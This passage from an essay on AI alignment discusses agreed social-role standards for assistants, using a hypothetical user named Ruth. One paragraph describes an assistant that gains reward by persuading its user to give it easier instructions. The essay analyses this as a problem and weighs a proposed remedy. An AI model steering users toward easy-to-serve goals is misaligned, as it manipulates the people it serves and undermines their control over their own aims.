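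Joint construction suits people who want a say in the result, but someone who rejects the whole process would refuse to take part, just as Helen would have refused a drafted directive. Suppose Ruth's disagreement with cooperation were 6, as high as her disagreement with an announcement. Cooperation would then score 3. Leaving her alone, which scores 6 and involves no disagreement, would be the best permitted option.

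### Agreed standards for an assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes no longer making it the general aim of alignment to satisfy people's preferences. An AI would instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and the people it affects would negotiate and agree on those standards. The proposal still allows reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to weigh cost against quality.

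Part of the argument concerns an incentive much like the one to steer Ruth. If an assistant earns a reward for carrying out whatever instructions it currently has, and adds up these rewards over time, it gains by persuading the user to give it easier instructions. Likewise, an assistant that served whichever weights Ruth had agreed to would gain by getting her to agree to weights that are easy to serve.

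The suggested remedy is an AI that compares plans only under the same sequence of instructions. It tries to do well whatever Ruth asks for, but has no preference about what she asks for, so it has no reason to influence her. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. A drawback for Ruth is that such an assistant also has no reason to warn her against a foolish instruction, unless its standards require it to.

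Suppose the agreed standard for an assistant required it to carry out lawful requests, mention serious risks once, and infer a user's wider values only with her permission. Ruth could then refuse the inference, and the assistant would write the applications she asked for without deciding whether she was really a careerist. It would no longer have to treat her refusal as a claim about her values or assign it a penalty. For a person who rejects the process, this is a better answer than joint construction because she doesn't have to take part in anything.

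The assistant would still have to guess at some of Ruth's wishes. If she asks for "a good job near my mother", it has to decide what she means by "good", and it becomes less helpful the more it asks. It would also be less useful when she is wrong about herself, since it would have no view of her to offer. She can reasonably accept these limitations for her own career, but they are harder to accept for someone who can't give instructions at all.

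Other people would also have helped write the standard, and Ruth might reject it too. Her complaint would then resemble a citizen's objection to a law she voted against, and it would no longer matter whether anyone had described her correctly. She could ask for a different rule or stop using the assistant. If an employer or a public service required her to use it, she could not stop, and her agreement to its standards would mean much less.
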